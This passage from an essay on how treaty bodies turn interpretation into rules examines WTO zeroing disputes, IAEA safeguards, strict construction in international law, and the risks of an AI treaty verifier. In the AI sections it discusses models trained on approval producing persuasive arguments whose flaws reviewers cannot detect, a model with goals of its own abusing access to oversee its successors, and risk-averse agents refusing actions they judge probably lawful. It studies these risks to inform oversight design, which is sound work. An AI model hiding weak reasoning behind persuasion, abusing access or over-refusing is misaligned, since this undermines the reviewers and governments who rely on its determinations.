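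Olof Larsson and Daniel Naurin's *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty* (2016) takes a middle position between the two. Judges cannot know in advance whether governments will succeed in overriding them, so cautious judges watch for signs and sometimes misread them. In a newer set of cases, Larsson and Naurin found a strong correlation between the governments' signals and the Court's rulings. They concluded that legal merit did not fully explain the correlation, which was consistent with the threat of override. They also found that the Court kept considerable freedom.

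The evidence probably supports a modest version of the objection. Governments seem to influence some rulings before the Court makes them, so its rulings are not purely its own invention. That influence works through judges who care how governments will react. But once the Court has ruled, governments that dislike the result need the votes to change it.

### Zeroing at the World Trade Organization

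The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a useful test because its members anticipated the problem and wrote rules to prevent it. Its panels decide trade disputes between governments, and the losing side could appeal to the seven-member Appellate Body. Article 3.2 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules provides that rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" in its agreements. Article 17.6(ii) of the Anti-Dumping Agreement goes further. If a provision "admits of more than one permissible interpretation", a panel must uphold a national measure that is based on any of them.

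Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than at home, and the importing country may charge a duty to make up the difference. Suppose a steel bar sells for $100 at home, and the exporter sells four of them in the United States for $90, $95, $105 and $110. The average export price is also $100, so there is no dumping. But an official who "zeroes" counts the two cheap sales as dumped by $10 and $5, and counts the two expensive ones as zero instead of −$5 and −$10. The total is $15 on sales of $400, a dumping margin of 3.75 per cent. An investigation must end if the margin is below 2 per cent, so this margin is high enough for a duty.

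The agreement does not mention zeroing. Article 2.4.2 normally requires officials to compare the average home-market price with the average of "all comparable export transactions", or to compare individual home-market sales with individual export sales. The word "all" counts against ignoring the expensive export sales when officials use averages. But the article governs "the investigation phase", so the United States argued that it could zero in the later reviews that set the final duties.

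The Appellate Body first ruled against a form of zeroing in 2001, in a case India brought against the European Communities. Over the following years, it extended the prohibition to other kinds of comparison and to the later reviews, mostly in cases against the United States. It reasoned that officials must assess dumping for an exporter's product as a whole, which they cannot do if they disregard some of the sales.

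Several panels were not persuaded. In December 2007 a panel ruling on Mexico's complaint about stainless steel duties followed its own reading, and the Appellate Body reversed it in April 2008. The Appellate Body held that adjudicators should answer the same legal question in the same way unless there are "cogent reasons" not to. According to von Bogdandy and Venzke, it was "deeply concerned" by the panel's decision and suggested that ignoring its earlier reports might breach a panel's duty to assess a case objectively. It relied on the trading system's aim of "security and predictability", a phrase from Article 3.2, which also forbids rulings from adding to members' obligations.

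In another zeroing case in 2009, one judge acknowledged in an anonymous separate opinion that both sides had arguments of substance, but wrote that "there must be an end to every great debate" and that members were entitled to rely on the outcome. The Appellate Body also explained why Article 17.6(ii) had not helped the United States. It reasoned that the Vienna rules are supposed to narrow the possible readings, so they should not produce two contradictory readings that are both permissible. This reasoning gives the clause very little effect in the cases where a government would most want to use it.

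The United States changed its practice, though perhaps not as the Appellate Body had hoped. In 2007 it stopped zeroing when comparing averages in new investigations, and in 2012 it changed how it handled later reviews. From 2013 it relied more on an exception in Article 2.4.2, meant for exporters who dump on some customers and charge others more. The exception allows officials to compare the average home price with individual export sales when export prices form such a pattern.

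The American argument for zeroing under this exception was partly mathematical. Let *N* be the average home price, let *P*₁ to *P*ₙ be the prices of the *n* export sales, and let *P̄* be their average. Adding up the difference for every sale gives

(*N* − *P*₁) + … + (*N* − *P*ₙ) = *n*(*N* − *P̄*)

The right-hand side is what comparing the averages would give. Without zeroing, the exception would therefore never change the result and would have served no purpose. In 2016 the Appellate Body answered that the exception covers only the sales that make up the pattern, so the sums can differ, and it prohibited zeroing there too. In April 2019 a panel hearing Canada's complaint about softwood lumber duties departed from established Appellate Body decisions and found zeroing permissible under the exception, as Ridi (2020) reports in *United States—Anti-dumping Measures Applying Differential Pricing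 Methodology to Softwood Lumber from Canada*.

That panel is good evidence that interpreters do not always treat similar cases the same way. But treating them differently took an unusually determined panel, and Canada appealed before anyone could adopt its report.

The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) accuses the Appellate Body of inventing the ban on zeroing, offering shifting reasons for it and trying to fill "gaps" with obligations that members had never accepted. It also objects that the "cogent reasons" standard takes over the members' power to interpret the agreements. It objects on constitutional grounds to rules that "three individuals sitting in Geneva" impose without the approval of Congress. A witness before the Senate Finance Committee (2020) quoted Robert Lighthizer, then the trade representative, as saying that governments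 were using lawsuits to win concessions "they could never get at the negotiating table".

Others thought the complaint was self-serving. The *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), given to reporters that February, calls the report "sophomoric" and points out that the United States has lost more WTO cases than any other country. An article from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, defends consistency because traders cannot rely on a phrase's meaning if it changes from one group of three judges to the next. The article accepts that the Appellate Body should be free to change its mind, but says it should do so cautiously. Hart and Murrill (2021), two lawyers at the Congressional Research Service, write in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body* that defenders also point to ambiguity in the agreements and to the flexibility inherent in treaty interpretation.

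The Appellate Body had to rule on the zeroing cases that governments brought, and its reading of "all" is reasonable. But Article 17.6(ii) required only that a government's reading be permissible, not that it be the most reasonable one. Several panels of trade specialists read the text the American way, so it is hard to believe that this reading was not even permissible.

The rulings were also very hard to reverse. Under the WTO's procedure, a report takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, including the member that won. A binding interpretation needs the support of three-quarters of the members, so when there were 164 members, 42 could block one. In November 2007 the chairman of the WTO talks on anti-dumping rules circulated a draft that would have allowed zeroing in some comparisons. Exporting countries had no reason to give up what they had won in the disputes, and many delegations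 objected. The chairman's next draft, a year later, had no agreed text on zeroing.

The United States then used a different veto, since members appoint Appellate Body judges by consensus. According to Hart and Murrill, the Obama administration blocked some appointments, including the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang in 2016 over "abstract discussions" in his opinions. The Trump administration blocked every appointment, and the Biden administration continued that policy. On 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had the three members it needed to decide an appeal. Since then, a government that loses before a panel has been able to appeal to a body that cannot hear the case. The panel's report then has no legal effect unless both sides agree to accept it. The European Union and several other members have set up an interim appeals system among themselves, which the United States has not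 joined.

So one powerful state could stop the Appellate Body from ruling but could not get the zeroing rulings changed. As a result, other members lost a working appeals court, even for disputes that had nothing to do with dumping.

### From declared to undeclared nuclear material

The IAEA also widened its interpretation of its powers, but governments took part at almost every stage. In its first decades of inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Agency mostly checked the nuclear material that states had declared, comparing each state's accounts with what inspectors could count, weigh and measure. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site where they had regularly inspected other buildings.

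The standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, gives the Agency the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. In the years after the Iraqi discovery, the Agency's Board of Governors confirmed that it should verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. To verify completeness, inspectors have to look for things the state has not declared.

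In 1995 the Agency's officials told the Board that existing agreements allowed some of the new methods they wanted, such as wiping surfaces for traces of uranium in places that inspectors could already enter. They thought the Agency needed new legal authority for others, including wider access to sites and more information about a state's nuclear industry. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol for these, which each state is free to accept or refuse. This division is close to the distinction between specifying a treaty and changing it, and the officials sought states' agreement to the changes.

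Member states had the same argument again over the "State-level concept", under which the Agency plans inspections for a state as a whole, using everything it knows, including open sources and information from other governments. It can therefore inspect two states with similar facilities differently. When officials moved to apply the concept more widely, Russia and several other governments protested in 2012 that they had never approved it and that it could let foreign intelligence and political bias decide who faced closer scrutiny. The director general responded with reports in 2013 and 2014, assuring members that the concept created no new rights or obligations and did not reinterpret existing ones.

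Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, has criticised the wider mandate, notably in *Iran's Nuclear Program and International Law* (2016). He reads the standard agreement as letting the Agency verify that a state has not diverted the material it declared. A general search for undeclared material needs the state's further consent, normally through the Additional Protocol. Each safeguards agreement is a treaty between the Agency and a particular state, so a Board resolution cannot enlarge it. If Joyner is right, Iran and other states faced demands they had never agreed to meet.

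Laura Rockwood, a former senior lawyer at the Agency, and others defend the wider reading. The agreement covers "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, and a state cannot narrow that scope by leaving something out of its declaration. The agreement also provides for special inspections when the Agency finds a state's information inadequate, which would be odd if the Agency were concerned only with declared material. Joyner's supporters can answer that the agreement applies safeguards "in accordance with" its own terms, and that those terms confine routine inspections largely to declared material. The defenders seem to have the better reading of what the Agency must find out, but Joyner's case is stronger on how far the Agency may go to do so without a new agreement. The Agency conceded much of that point by asking for the Additional Protocol.

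Later practice also supports the defenders, though less decisively than they sometimes suggest. At their 2010 review conference, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed verifying that declarations are both correct and complete. Under the conclusions that the UN General Assembly annexed, a conference decision can express an agreement about what a treaty means if the parties agree in substance. But the disputed powers come from the separate safeguards agreements, so the conference was not straightforwardly interpreting its own treaty. A government that disliked the wider reading would have had to persuade the Board to drop it, and most governors had good reasons to keep it after Iraq. In 2014 Russia and the other critics got written assurances about the State-level concept, and the Agency kept using it.

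## What changes when the interpreter is an AI

Repeated interpretation becomes rule-making when four conditions hold: the interpreter has to choose among readings, it treats like cases alike, it shapes what states do, and its rulings are hard to reverse. Treaty bodies staffed by people have met these conditions to varying degrees. An AI verifier would affect all four, strengthening some and weakening others. No treaty has used one, so arguments for and against it rely on inferences from how current models behave and on legal scholars' predictions.

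### More borderline acts to classify

Treaty bodies run by people never examine most borderline conduct. By 2009 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had dealt with seven suspect states. If an AI verifier monitored 2,000 data centres under the draft treaty against superintelligence, each running 50 jobs a day, it would see 100,000 jobs a day. If one job in 10,000 were borderline, that would be ten borderline jobs a day, or about 3,650 a year.

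A board can leave an awkward question of interpretation off its agenda, but an AI monitor that must mark every job as compliant or not has to resolve it. Even a monitor that reports only violations resolves it in practice, because developers will treat any job it doesn't report as permitted.

The ability to handle more cases may also change what a term means. John Carlson rejected the literal reading of "non-compliance" in nuclear safeguards partly because late inventories would fill the board's agenda. An AI verifier could process every late inventory, which would remove that reason but not his argument from the purpose of the procedure. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe a similar worry about domestic law. Automated compliance resembles perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they support the law, as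 with speed limits. Comprehensive monitoring of European data protection law, for example, could lead to enforcement of rules that authorities now rarely enforce, even where legislators never meant anyone to apply them so aggressively. States probably accept some treaty wording on the understanding that it won't be enforced so aggressively either.

More detailed treaties could leave an AI verifier with fewer choices. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states could write much longer texts for AI systems, with separate obligations for individual military bases or submarine cables and conditional rules for technologies that do not exist yet. If this made borderline jobs ten times rarer, the monitor in the example would still face one a day. The article also accepts that longer texts may introduce new ambiguities. It adds that negotiators sometimes agree only on superficial ideas, and a model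 that can read longer texts does not help them agree on the details.

### Consistency within and between versions

A single model could judge every party and search all its past determinations before making a new one, which would make its first ruling on a question very important. Suppose a case is so close that the model would find a violation in 60 out of 100 attempts. If it judges every such case afresh, about 60 per cent of the accused states will lose. If it follows its first ruling, it will treat states more equally because they will all lose or all win, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the reading it usually rejects will govern every later case.

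In the experiment on chatbot principles, one model's repeated answers agreed only about 80 per cent of the time. The parties could get more consistent verdicts by running each case five times and taking the majority. If the model gives one verdict with a probability of 0.89, two single answers agree 80 per cent of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), while two majorities of five agree about 98 per cent of the time.

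Taking the majority of repeated runs does not remove the effect of wording or of a new version of the AI. Suppose the old version finds a violation in 60 per cent of attempts and the new one in 40 per cent. If the operator runs each version 101 times and takes the majority, the old version will find a violation and the new one will clear the state, each about 98 per cent of the time. Each version will look reliable, but the two will usually contradict each other.

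An AI verifier would probably rule consistently if the parties froze the model, fixed the form of the question and had an earlier ruling that depended on one measurable fact, such as the distance between two buildings. Its rulings would probably vary on new questions with many relevant factors, such as how much protective work on pathogens is too much, especially if each government phrased the question itself.

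A panel of different models might not solve the problem. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments suggesting that models in a debate often switch from correct to incorrect answers in response to the others' reasoning, even when the more competent models are in the majority. It may be safer to collect each model's verdict before it sees the others' arguments.

### Directives before any ruling

A government could privately test a plan on a copy of an AI verifier and revise it until the answer was favourable, which it usually cannot do with a judge.

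In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted a form of law that works rather like this. Lawmakers usually choose between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, which is clear but stays the same in bad weather. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, which allows for the weather but leaves the driver to work out the right speed. Casey and Niblett expect lawmakers to set a goal instead, and machines to translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands called "micro-directives". The machine then picks the command that fits the situation and sends it to the person concerned, without any further action by a legislator or judge. A driver might receive a speed limit based on the road and the current weather.

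Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) cites the takedown notice under American copyright law as a present-day example. The notice directs a website to remove a particular item, rather than to respect copyright in general.

A treaty could acquire microdirectives without anyone planning them. Suppose a laboratory wants to grow anthrax bacteria for a livestock vaccine, and its ministry asks a copy of the verifier whether 256 litres would be lawful under the Biological Weapons Convention. If the answer is yes, the ministry asks about 384 litres, and if no, about 128. Each answer halves the remaining range, so nine questions locate a limit between 0 and 512 litres to within a litre. If the limit is 317 litres, the laboratory builds a tank of that size. The convention contains no such number, the parties never agreed on one, and no one has made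 a determination. Other governments that put the same questions to the same model would probably get about the same limit.

In time, officials might not need to ask. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss AI agents that judge whether an action is legal by predicting what a court would do. Agents working for governments could similarly predict what the verifier would decide and adjust their plans before any official saw them.

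In Casey and Niblett's design, lawmakers choose the goal and the machine works out the commands. But the parties to a treaty may have left a word like "quantities" open because they disagreed about the goal, for instance about how to weigh vaccine research against the risk of a hidden weapons programme. If so, a model that turns "quantities" into a number of litres also sets part of the goal.

The Vienna rules tell an interpreter to consider the parties' later conduct, which could seem to confirm an AI verifier's interpretation. A verifier that examined the world's vaccine laboratories might find nearly all of them below 317 litres, but only because they had all consulted the verifier. *Treaty-Following AI* cites the danger of "self-reinforcing interpretative loops" as a reason for human lawyers to limit their use of AI. A careful verifier would ask why the laboratories had stopped at that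 size, but it could not learn the reason from a list of tanks.

Advance questions could also help states contest a reading. If the operator published every question and answer, a government that thought 317 litres too generous could object before anyone built a tank. Private questions are riskier, because a state that wants to cheat can use them to learn how close to the limit it can go. Keeping the model secret would only partly solve this, since a government with good engineers could train an imitation on published determinations, while poorer governments would have to guess.

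### Frozen law and silent change

Rebecca Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, argues that automated judging could stop the law from developing. She writes about American courts, where judges adapt old rules to new circumstances. Judges learn from experience, and when they retire, younger people with different views replace them. An AI system trained on past decisions does not change by itself. Someone has to pay to retrain it, and may not do so unless the law requires it. Crootof compares such a system to an Amazon recruitment program that learned to mark down women because its training data reflected who had succeeded at the company before.

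Crootof also expects institutions to resist changing the software. Officials build procedures around it, and groups that benefit from its decisions lobby to keep it. People may not even realise that the software contains a legal choice, which would be obvious in a statute. She concludes that rules in software may become as hard to change as written law, and arguably harder.

Part of this argument has weakened since 2019. A current language model can use a new document without retraining, so if a treaty's parties adopted a new interpretation, the operator could add it to the verifier's instructions the same day. But the parties would still have to adopt it, and if that required unanimity, a state that had gained from the old reading could refuse, as exporting countries refused to give up the rulings on zeroing.

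Replacing the model creates the opposite danger. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whose proposal Crootof cites, would replace AI judges every three years to keep up with changing values. Human courts usually change one judge at a time, whereas a new model replaces the whole bench at once. If a new version agreed with the old one on 99 per cent of 10,000 past cases, it would still decide 100 of them differently on the same text and facts. Some of these changes would correct mistakes, but others would alter what the treaty required, a change that states would normally have to negotiate. Unless someone reran the old cases, a government might learn about a change only when the verifier found a violation in conduct that the previous version had accepted the year before.

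Whoever controls the model can also influence how it interprets the treaty. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that the power to settle meanings may move from publicly accountable people to those who design and deploy models. One of their examples is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI whose answers tracked Musk's posts. Treaty parties would not tolerate a verifier whose interpretation of "training run" followed the opinions of a company's owner, but they might have trouble noticing a subtler influence.

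*Treaty-Following AI* treats continuity between model versions as an open problem. A treaty could require today's models to ensure their successors comply with it, but they would need wide access and authority to do so. The article suggests that most states might refuse to grant this, and that a model with goals of its own could abuse the access. Another option is to lock certified models against changes, but this brings back the problem Crootof describes.

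The parties could instead use a fixed version of the model. Before replacing it, they could run the new version on the archived cases, publish every verdict that changes, and vote on the replacement. If the vote had to be unanimous, one state could keep an outdated model in service, but if the operator could decide alone, the treaty's meaning could change without any government's consent.

### Agents' decisions as state practice

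*Treaty-Following AI* considers whether the AI agents that states would deploy could help settle a treaty's meaning through their own conduct, an idea the article calls contentious. Each agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, all of them recorded. If lawyers accepted those decisions as state practice, the record could help stabilise the treaty's meaning and protect it from false evidence planted online.

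An AI agent's decision would first have to count as an act of the state. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state answers for the conduct of its own organs (Article 4) and of bodies that it empowers to exercise governmental authority (Article 5). It also answers for conduct that it instructs, directs or controls (Article 8) or that it acknowledges and adopts as its own (Article 11). *Treaty-Following AI* argues that a state controls an agent if it gives the agent its instructions, supplies its computing power and can switch it off. The main obstacle is the Commission's commentary, which requires an act of the state to involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". The paper replies that this requires only some human involvement, which people provide by deploying and configuring the agents.

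Even if that reply succeeds, attribution doesn't show what a government thinks the law is. A state may be responsible for a soldier who loots a shop, but that doesn't mean it considers looting lawful. Customary law therefore requires both a general practice and *opinio juris*, the states' belief that the law requires or permits the practice. Practice under a treaty must likewise reflect agreement on its meaning, so a government that stops testing nuclear weapons because it has run out of money has not interpreted the test ban.

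It is hard to say whose belief an agent's refusal would express. The ministers who approved the agent may never have considered the question it decided. An agent that accepted at most a 20 per cent risk of breaking the law would also refuse an action it considered 70 per cent likely to be lawful. Thousands of such refusals might look like evidence of a broad prohibition, even though the agent thought the treaty probably contained none.

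The size of the record could also mislead. Repetition can add weight to practice under a treaty, but a million decisions by copies of one model are closer to one opinion repeated a million times than to a million separate opinions. If the number of decisions counted, a rich state could also create more practice than a poor one by running more agents.

The parties could state in the treaty whether agents' decisions count. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a treaty might even direct its agents to look mainly at the practice of other agents, so that their readings converge. This could produce a very stable meaning, but governments might have little part in forming it.

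An AI verifier is further from state practice than these agents are, because it acts for all the parties together.

### Reviewing a more skilful arguer

Governments might try to keep control by reviewing the verifier's reasons. In the example with 3,650 borderline cases a year, spending two working days on each would take 7,300 days, or full-time work for about 33 lawyers. A large foreign ministry could afford to employ them, but many of the 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could not.

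The reviewers would also have to recognise bad arguments. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, the common training method of rewarding a model for answers people like can make it more convincing without making it better at the task. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that a model skilled enough at legal reasoning could justify its conclusions so well that flaws in its arguments would be practically undetectable. Lawyers are especially vulnerable to this because they can often check a legal conclusion only through more legal argument.

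Let *e* be the share of determinations that rest on a bad argument, and *r* the chance that a reviewer recognises one. If the reviewers read *n* determinations picked at random, their chance of catching at least one bad argument is

1 − (1 − *er*)ⁿ

If *e* is 2 per cent, and the reviewers read 100 determinations and recognise every bad argument, they have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. If good writing causes them to miss nine bad arguments out of ten, *r* is 0.1 and their chance falls to 18 per cent. They would then have to read about 1,000 determinations to restore the 87 per cent chance.

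Crootof gives other reasons to doubt human review. People may accept a system's conclusion despite contrary evidence, and they lose skills they stop using. If a judge attracts more criticism for overruling an algorithm than for agreeing with it, she has a reason to agree. But an accused government has strong reasons to reject a finding against it, and would probably use its own AI system to look for flaws. Misplaced trust is therefore more likely among states with no stake in the case, and their votes may decide it.

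Reviewers could test an AI verifier in ways that do not depend on the quality of its argument. They could rerun a case with the names of the accuser and the accused swapped, or with a fact removed that should not matter, and see whether the verdict changed. They could also slip in invented cases whose answers the parties had agreed in advance. These tests can expose bias and instability, but they cannot show which of two defensible readings the parties should prefer.

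### Equal treatment and the appetite for power

The ability to rerun cases is also one of the better arguments for an AI verifier. Crootof notes that human judges become inconsistent when tired, hungry or bored, and cites a study of Louisiana juvenile courts in which judges tended to impose harsher sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. On the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, diplomacy was probably the larger problem. No one could have asked its governors to forget that South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea and then decide the case again. The parties could rerun a model without that fact, and a small state without powerful allies might value this protection against diplomatic influence.

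Published reasons would help too, even though a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. If the published reason is that a laboratory's tank is too large for its number of animals, the losing government can calculate the same ratio for every other laboratory and complain if the verifier has cleared one with a higher ratio. The Agency's board never stated a test that Egypt or Iran could have used in this way.

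An AI verifier might also have less interest than human officials in expanding its own powers, because it needs no salary or promotion. People who work for an international body have careers and budgets that may benefit from a wider mandate, whether or not the American complaints of overreach by the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body were fair.

Training could still push an AI verifier towards reading prohibitions broadly. This may happen if developers reward it for every violation it finds that experts later confirm, but do not penalise it enough for false accusations. The models that judged chatbot answers already leaned towards broad readings without instructions on how to interpret the wording.

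Complaints could have a similar effect. Susan Morse, whose work Crootof discusses, points out that tax software attracts challenges when it is too lenient with users, while an automated benefits system attracts them when it is too strict with claimants. Each operator therefore has a reason to err in the direction that attracts fewer challenges. If an operator retrained a verifier after every serious protest, its readings would move towards those of the governments that protested most effectively. The organisation running the verifier would also still have its own staff and budget.

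### Rulings without precedential force

The parties could try to stop rule-making by declaring that no determination has any force in later cases. But international courts have no binding precedent, and their earlier decisions still carry weight. In a note, Crootof cites Brian Soucek's work on American decisions that officially set no precedent but act as precedent anyway, and can magnify mistakes over time.

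Michael Coenen's *Rules Against Rulification* (2014) studied a related prohibition. The US Supreme Court sometimes adopts a flexible standard and discourages lower courts from turning it into fixed rules ("rulification"). Coenen is mostly critical of such prohibitions because they exclude lower courts from law-making and so make it harder for the Supreme Court to refine its own standards. Treaty parties might not mind this exclusion, since they want to keep the interpreter out of law-making. But Coenen also finds that the prohibitions make judging less transparent and promote "apparent, but not actual, uniformity", because courts all recite the same standard while applying it differently.

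With a single AI verifier, the result could be nearly the reverse. The operator could forbid it to cite past determinations and even block its access to them, but every case would still go to the same model. If the model would find a violation in 95 out of 100 attempts at a certain kind of case, two separate attempts would agree about 90 per cent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), even with no access to each other's results. Governments would soon notice the pattern and plan around it. The verifier would be applying something close to a rule that officially did not exist, and an accused state would have no earlier opinion to criticise or distinguish from its own case.

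Past rulings could also influence later versions of the verifier through training. Governments, journalists and scholars would discuss the rulings online, and the developers might train the next version on those discussions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that people also reuse models' outputs as "ground truth" in datasets for testing other systems. To keep past rulings from influencing the next version, developers would have to remove them, and most commentary on them, from the training data.

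Denying rulings precedential force would still have some legal value. An accused state could argue about the text without first having to show "cogent reasons" for departing from an earlier ruling. Other governments would also have less need to protest every ruling they disliked.

Before signing, the parties could measure how much access to earlier rulings affects the verifier's consistency. They would give it pairs of similar cases, once with access to its earlier rulings and once without, and compare how often the two verdicts in a pair matched. The difference would probably be small in fairly clear cases and large in close ones. If the model had a 60 per cent chance of finding a violation, then without access to its earlier rulings it would decide two identical cases differently 48 per cent of the time. Taking the majority verdict from many attempts would make the verdicts match again,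 but it would also bring back the unwritten rule. In close cases, the parties could therefore avoid rule-making only by accepting that two states might receive opposite verdicts for the same conduct.

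## Requiring strict construction

States that worry an AI verifier would make rules for them could instruct it to read their obligations narrowly. Under strict construction, conduct that the text does not clearly forbid is not a violation, so the accused state wins every unclear case. International judges have disagreed about this approach for a century. They have often endorsed it in principle but have seldom let it decide a case.

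### Three instructions that sound alike

Telling a verifier to "read the treaty strictly" could mean applying the words literally, without considering the treaty's purpose. It could also mean resolving doubt in favour of the state whose freedom is at stake, a rule that matters only when the verifier finds two defensible meanings. Or it could mean that a state may do anything the treaty does not mention.

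These instructions can lead to opposite rulings in the same case. A literal reading of the INF Treaty's definition of a cruise missile banned American armed drones, while resolving doubt in favor of the accused state would have allowed them. In the test shaft case, a literal reader might find that the state failed to "prevent" a nuclear explosion, but a reader who treats silence as permission would clear the state because Article I of the test-ban treaty does not mention preparations.

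He and colleagues gave their models twelve reading methods. One of them, Omitted Case, bars a reader from adding what a text leaves out. When the models had no instructions, their verdicts matched restrictive methods like this one least. Parties that want a treaty's silence to mean permission would probably have to instruct an AI verifier to read it that way.

### The canal and the collision

On 21 March 1921, German officials stopped the Wimbledon from entering the Kiel Canal. A French company had chartered the English steamship to carry 4,200 tons of munitions to the Polish naval base at Danzig. Poland had been fighting Soviet Russia, and Germany said letting the cargo through would breach its neutrality. But Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal "free and open" to the ships of all nations at peace with it.

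The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided the case in 1923. The judges accepted that Article 380 limited Germany's sovereignty, and that this was a reason to read it restrictively in case of doubt. Although Germany relied on this principle, they ruled against it by nine votes to three, because a restrictive reading could not contradict the article's plain terms. The case still became an authority for the principle. *The S.S. Wimbledon* (1933), a published report of the case, lists "Restrictive Interpretation in Case of Doubt" among its points of law.

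The German lawyer Walther Schücking, one of the dissenting judges, argued that Germany had never expressly given up its right to take special measures in times of war or neutrality (Schücking 1923). The Suez and Panama treaties opened those canals "in time of war as in time of peace", but Article 380 lacked these words. He plainly distinguished resolving doubt in Germany's favor from reading literally, since he conceded that his restrictive reading might go against the purely literal sense of the article.

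The court narrowed the principle further in 1929, in the *Case Relating to the Territorial Jurisdiction of the International Commission of the River Oder*. Poland wanted to keep an international commission off the Polish stretches of two tributaries. The judges held that unclear grammar alone did not justify the reading most favourable to a state's freedom. A court could adopt that reading only if the parties' intention remained doubtful after it had tried every other method of interpretation. The court ruled against Poland, also by nine votes to three.

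The idea that silence means permission comes from a different case. In 1926 the French steamer Lotus hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law allowing the prosecution. In 1927 the court held that France had to find a rule forbidding it, because "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". The judges were tied, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

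The Lotus case was about general international law, and the judges found no rule in that law that settled the point. A state that relies on the case in a treaty dispute must first show that the treaty is silent, and the parties often disagree about that.

Hersch Lauterpacht, a British lawyer who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, attacked restrictive interpretation in a 1949 article. He argued that courts often recited the principle but hardly ever based a decision on it. Nearly every treaty obligation limits a state's sovereignty, so a presumption against such limits would work against almost every treaty. It also conflicts with the principle of effectiveness, which favors the meaning that lets a treaty achieve something. Lord McNair, another British judge, also doubted such presumptions. In *Miscellaneous Points*, a chapter of his treatise on treaties, he discusses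 two legal opinions that relied on a presumption against unusual rights, and he thinks their conclusions would have been the same without it.

### Tourists on the San Juan River

An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the San Juan River and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua translated this as "with articles of trade", which would cover cargo but not tourists. Costa Rica translated it as "for the purposes of commerce". Nicaragua argued that its reading should prevail because Costa Rica's right limited Nicaragua's sovereignty.

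The International Court of Justice's *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009) judgment rejected that argument. The judges agreed that nobody should presume that a state has limited its sovereignty over its territory. But they held that when a treaty does contain such a limit, a court must interpret it "like any other provision of a treaty", using the text and the other usual evidence of what the parties intended. They also saw no reason to start with an unusually broad reading.

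They then settled the meaning without any presumption. The Spanish phrase continues "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", which makes sense after "commerce" but not after "articles of trade". Elsewhere, the treaty used "objetos" to mean purposes. An unratified agreement from the previous year had used "artículos" for goods.

The parties also disputed the meaning of "comercio", which Nicaragua said had meant trade in goods in 1858. *Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights (Costa Rica v. Nicaragua)*, a note on the case in the *American Journal of International Law*, identifies the choice between original and evolving meaning as one of the main issues. The court held that parties who use a general word in a treaty of unlimited duration normally expect its meaning to develop. Costa Rica could therefore carry tourists on the river, but could not use it for police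 patrols.

The judgment leaves little room for an AI verifier to presume on its own that unclear terms should be read narrowly. But the judgment concerned a treaty whose parties had not chosen a method of interpretation, and it does not prevent other states from choosing one.

### Writing the instruction down

States required strict construction in the 1998 Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Article 22(2) requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly and forbids them to extend it by analogy, so they cannot fill a gap in the law with a similar crime. If the definition is ambiguous, they must interpret it in favour of the person being investigated, prosecuted or convicted. Neither the ban on analogy nor the rule on ambiguity requires judges to read the definition literally.

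The usual reason for such rules is that people facing prison should have been able to know beforehand what the law forbade. Dong and colleagues note that American courts sometimes go further and strike down a criminal statute so vague that ordinary people would have to guess what it means.

A state needs the protection of strict construction less than a defendant does, because it helped write the treaty and employs lawyers to read it. The argument for it is stronger when a finding of violation has severe consequences. Under the draft treaty against superintelligence, other governments could cite a violation to justify sabotage or air strikes, so a state would have good reason to want a clear warning first.

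An interpreter may give a written instruction little effect, as the United States found with the trade clauses against adding to members' obligations. The word "strictly" is also vague, so parties to a treaty with an AI verifier could try to replace it with a number.

### A 95 per cent rule

The instruction might read: "The verifier shall declare a violation only if at least 95 per cent of a panel of reasonable interpreters would find one." No treaty contains such a rule. The panel could consist of people, models or both, all working from the same established facts.

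He et al. call a way of reading "reasonable" if it relies on the rule's text, has some logical or practical support, and reaches its verdict without contradicting itself. Emphasising a treaty's purpose and staying close to its words would both qualify. The 95 per cent rule only resolves doubt in the accused state's favour when these approaches produce different verdicts, and doesn't require verifiers to use either one.

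Size matters because any panel is a sample of the reasonable interpreters it might have included. With five members, 95 per cent means unanimity. With 20 members, 19 votes are enough. Suppose that 90 per cent of all reasonable interpreters would find a violation, which is too few under the rule. If the members vote independently, the chance that at least 19 of 20 find a violation anyway is

0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.39

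A panel of 100 would make the same mistake only about 6 per cent of the time.

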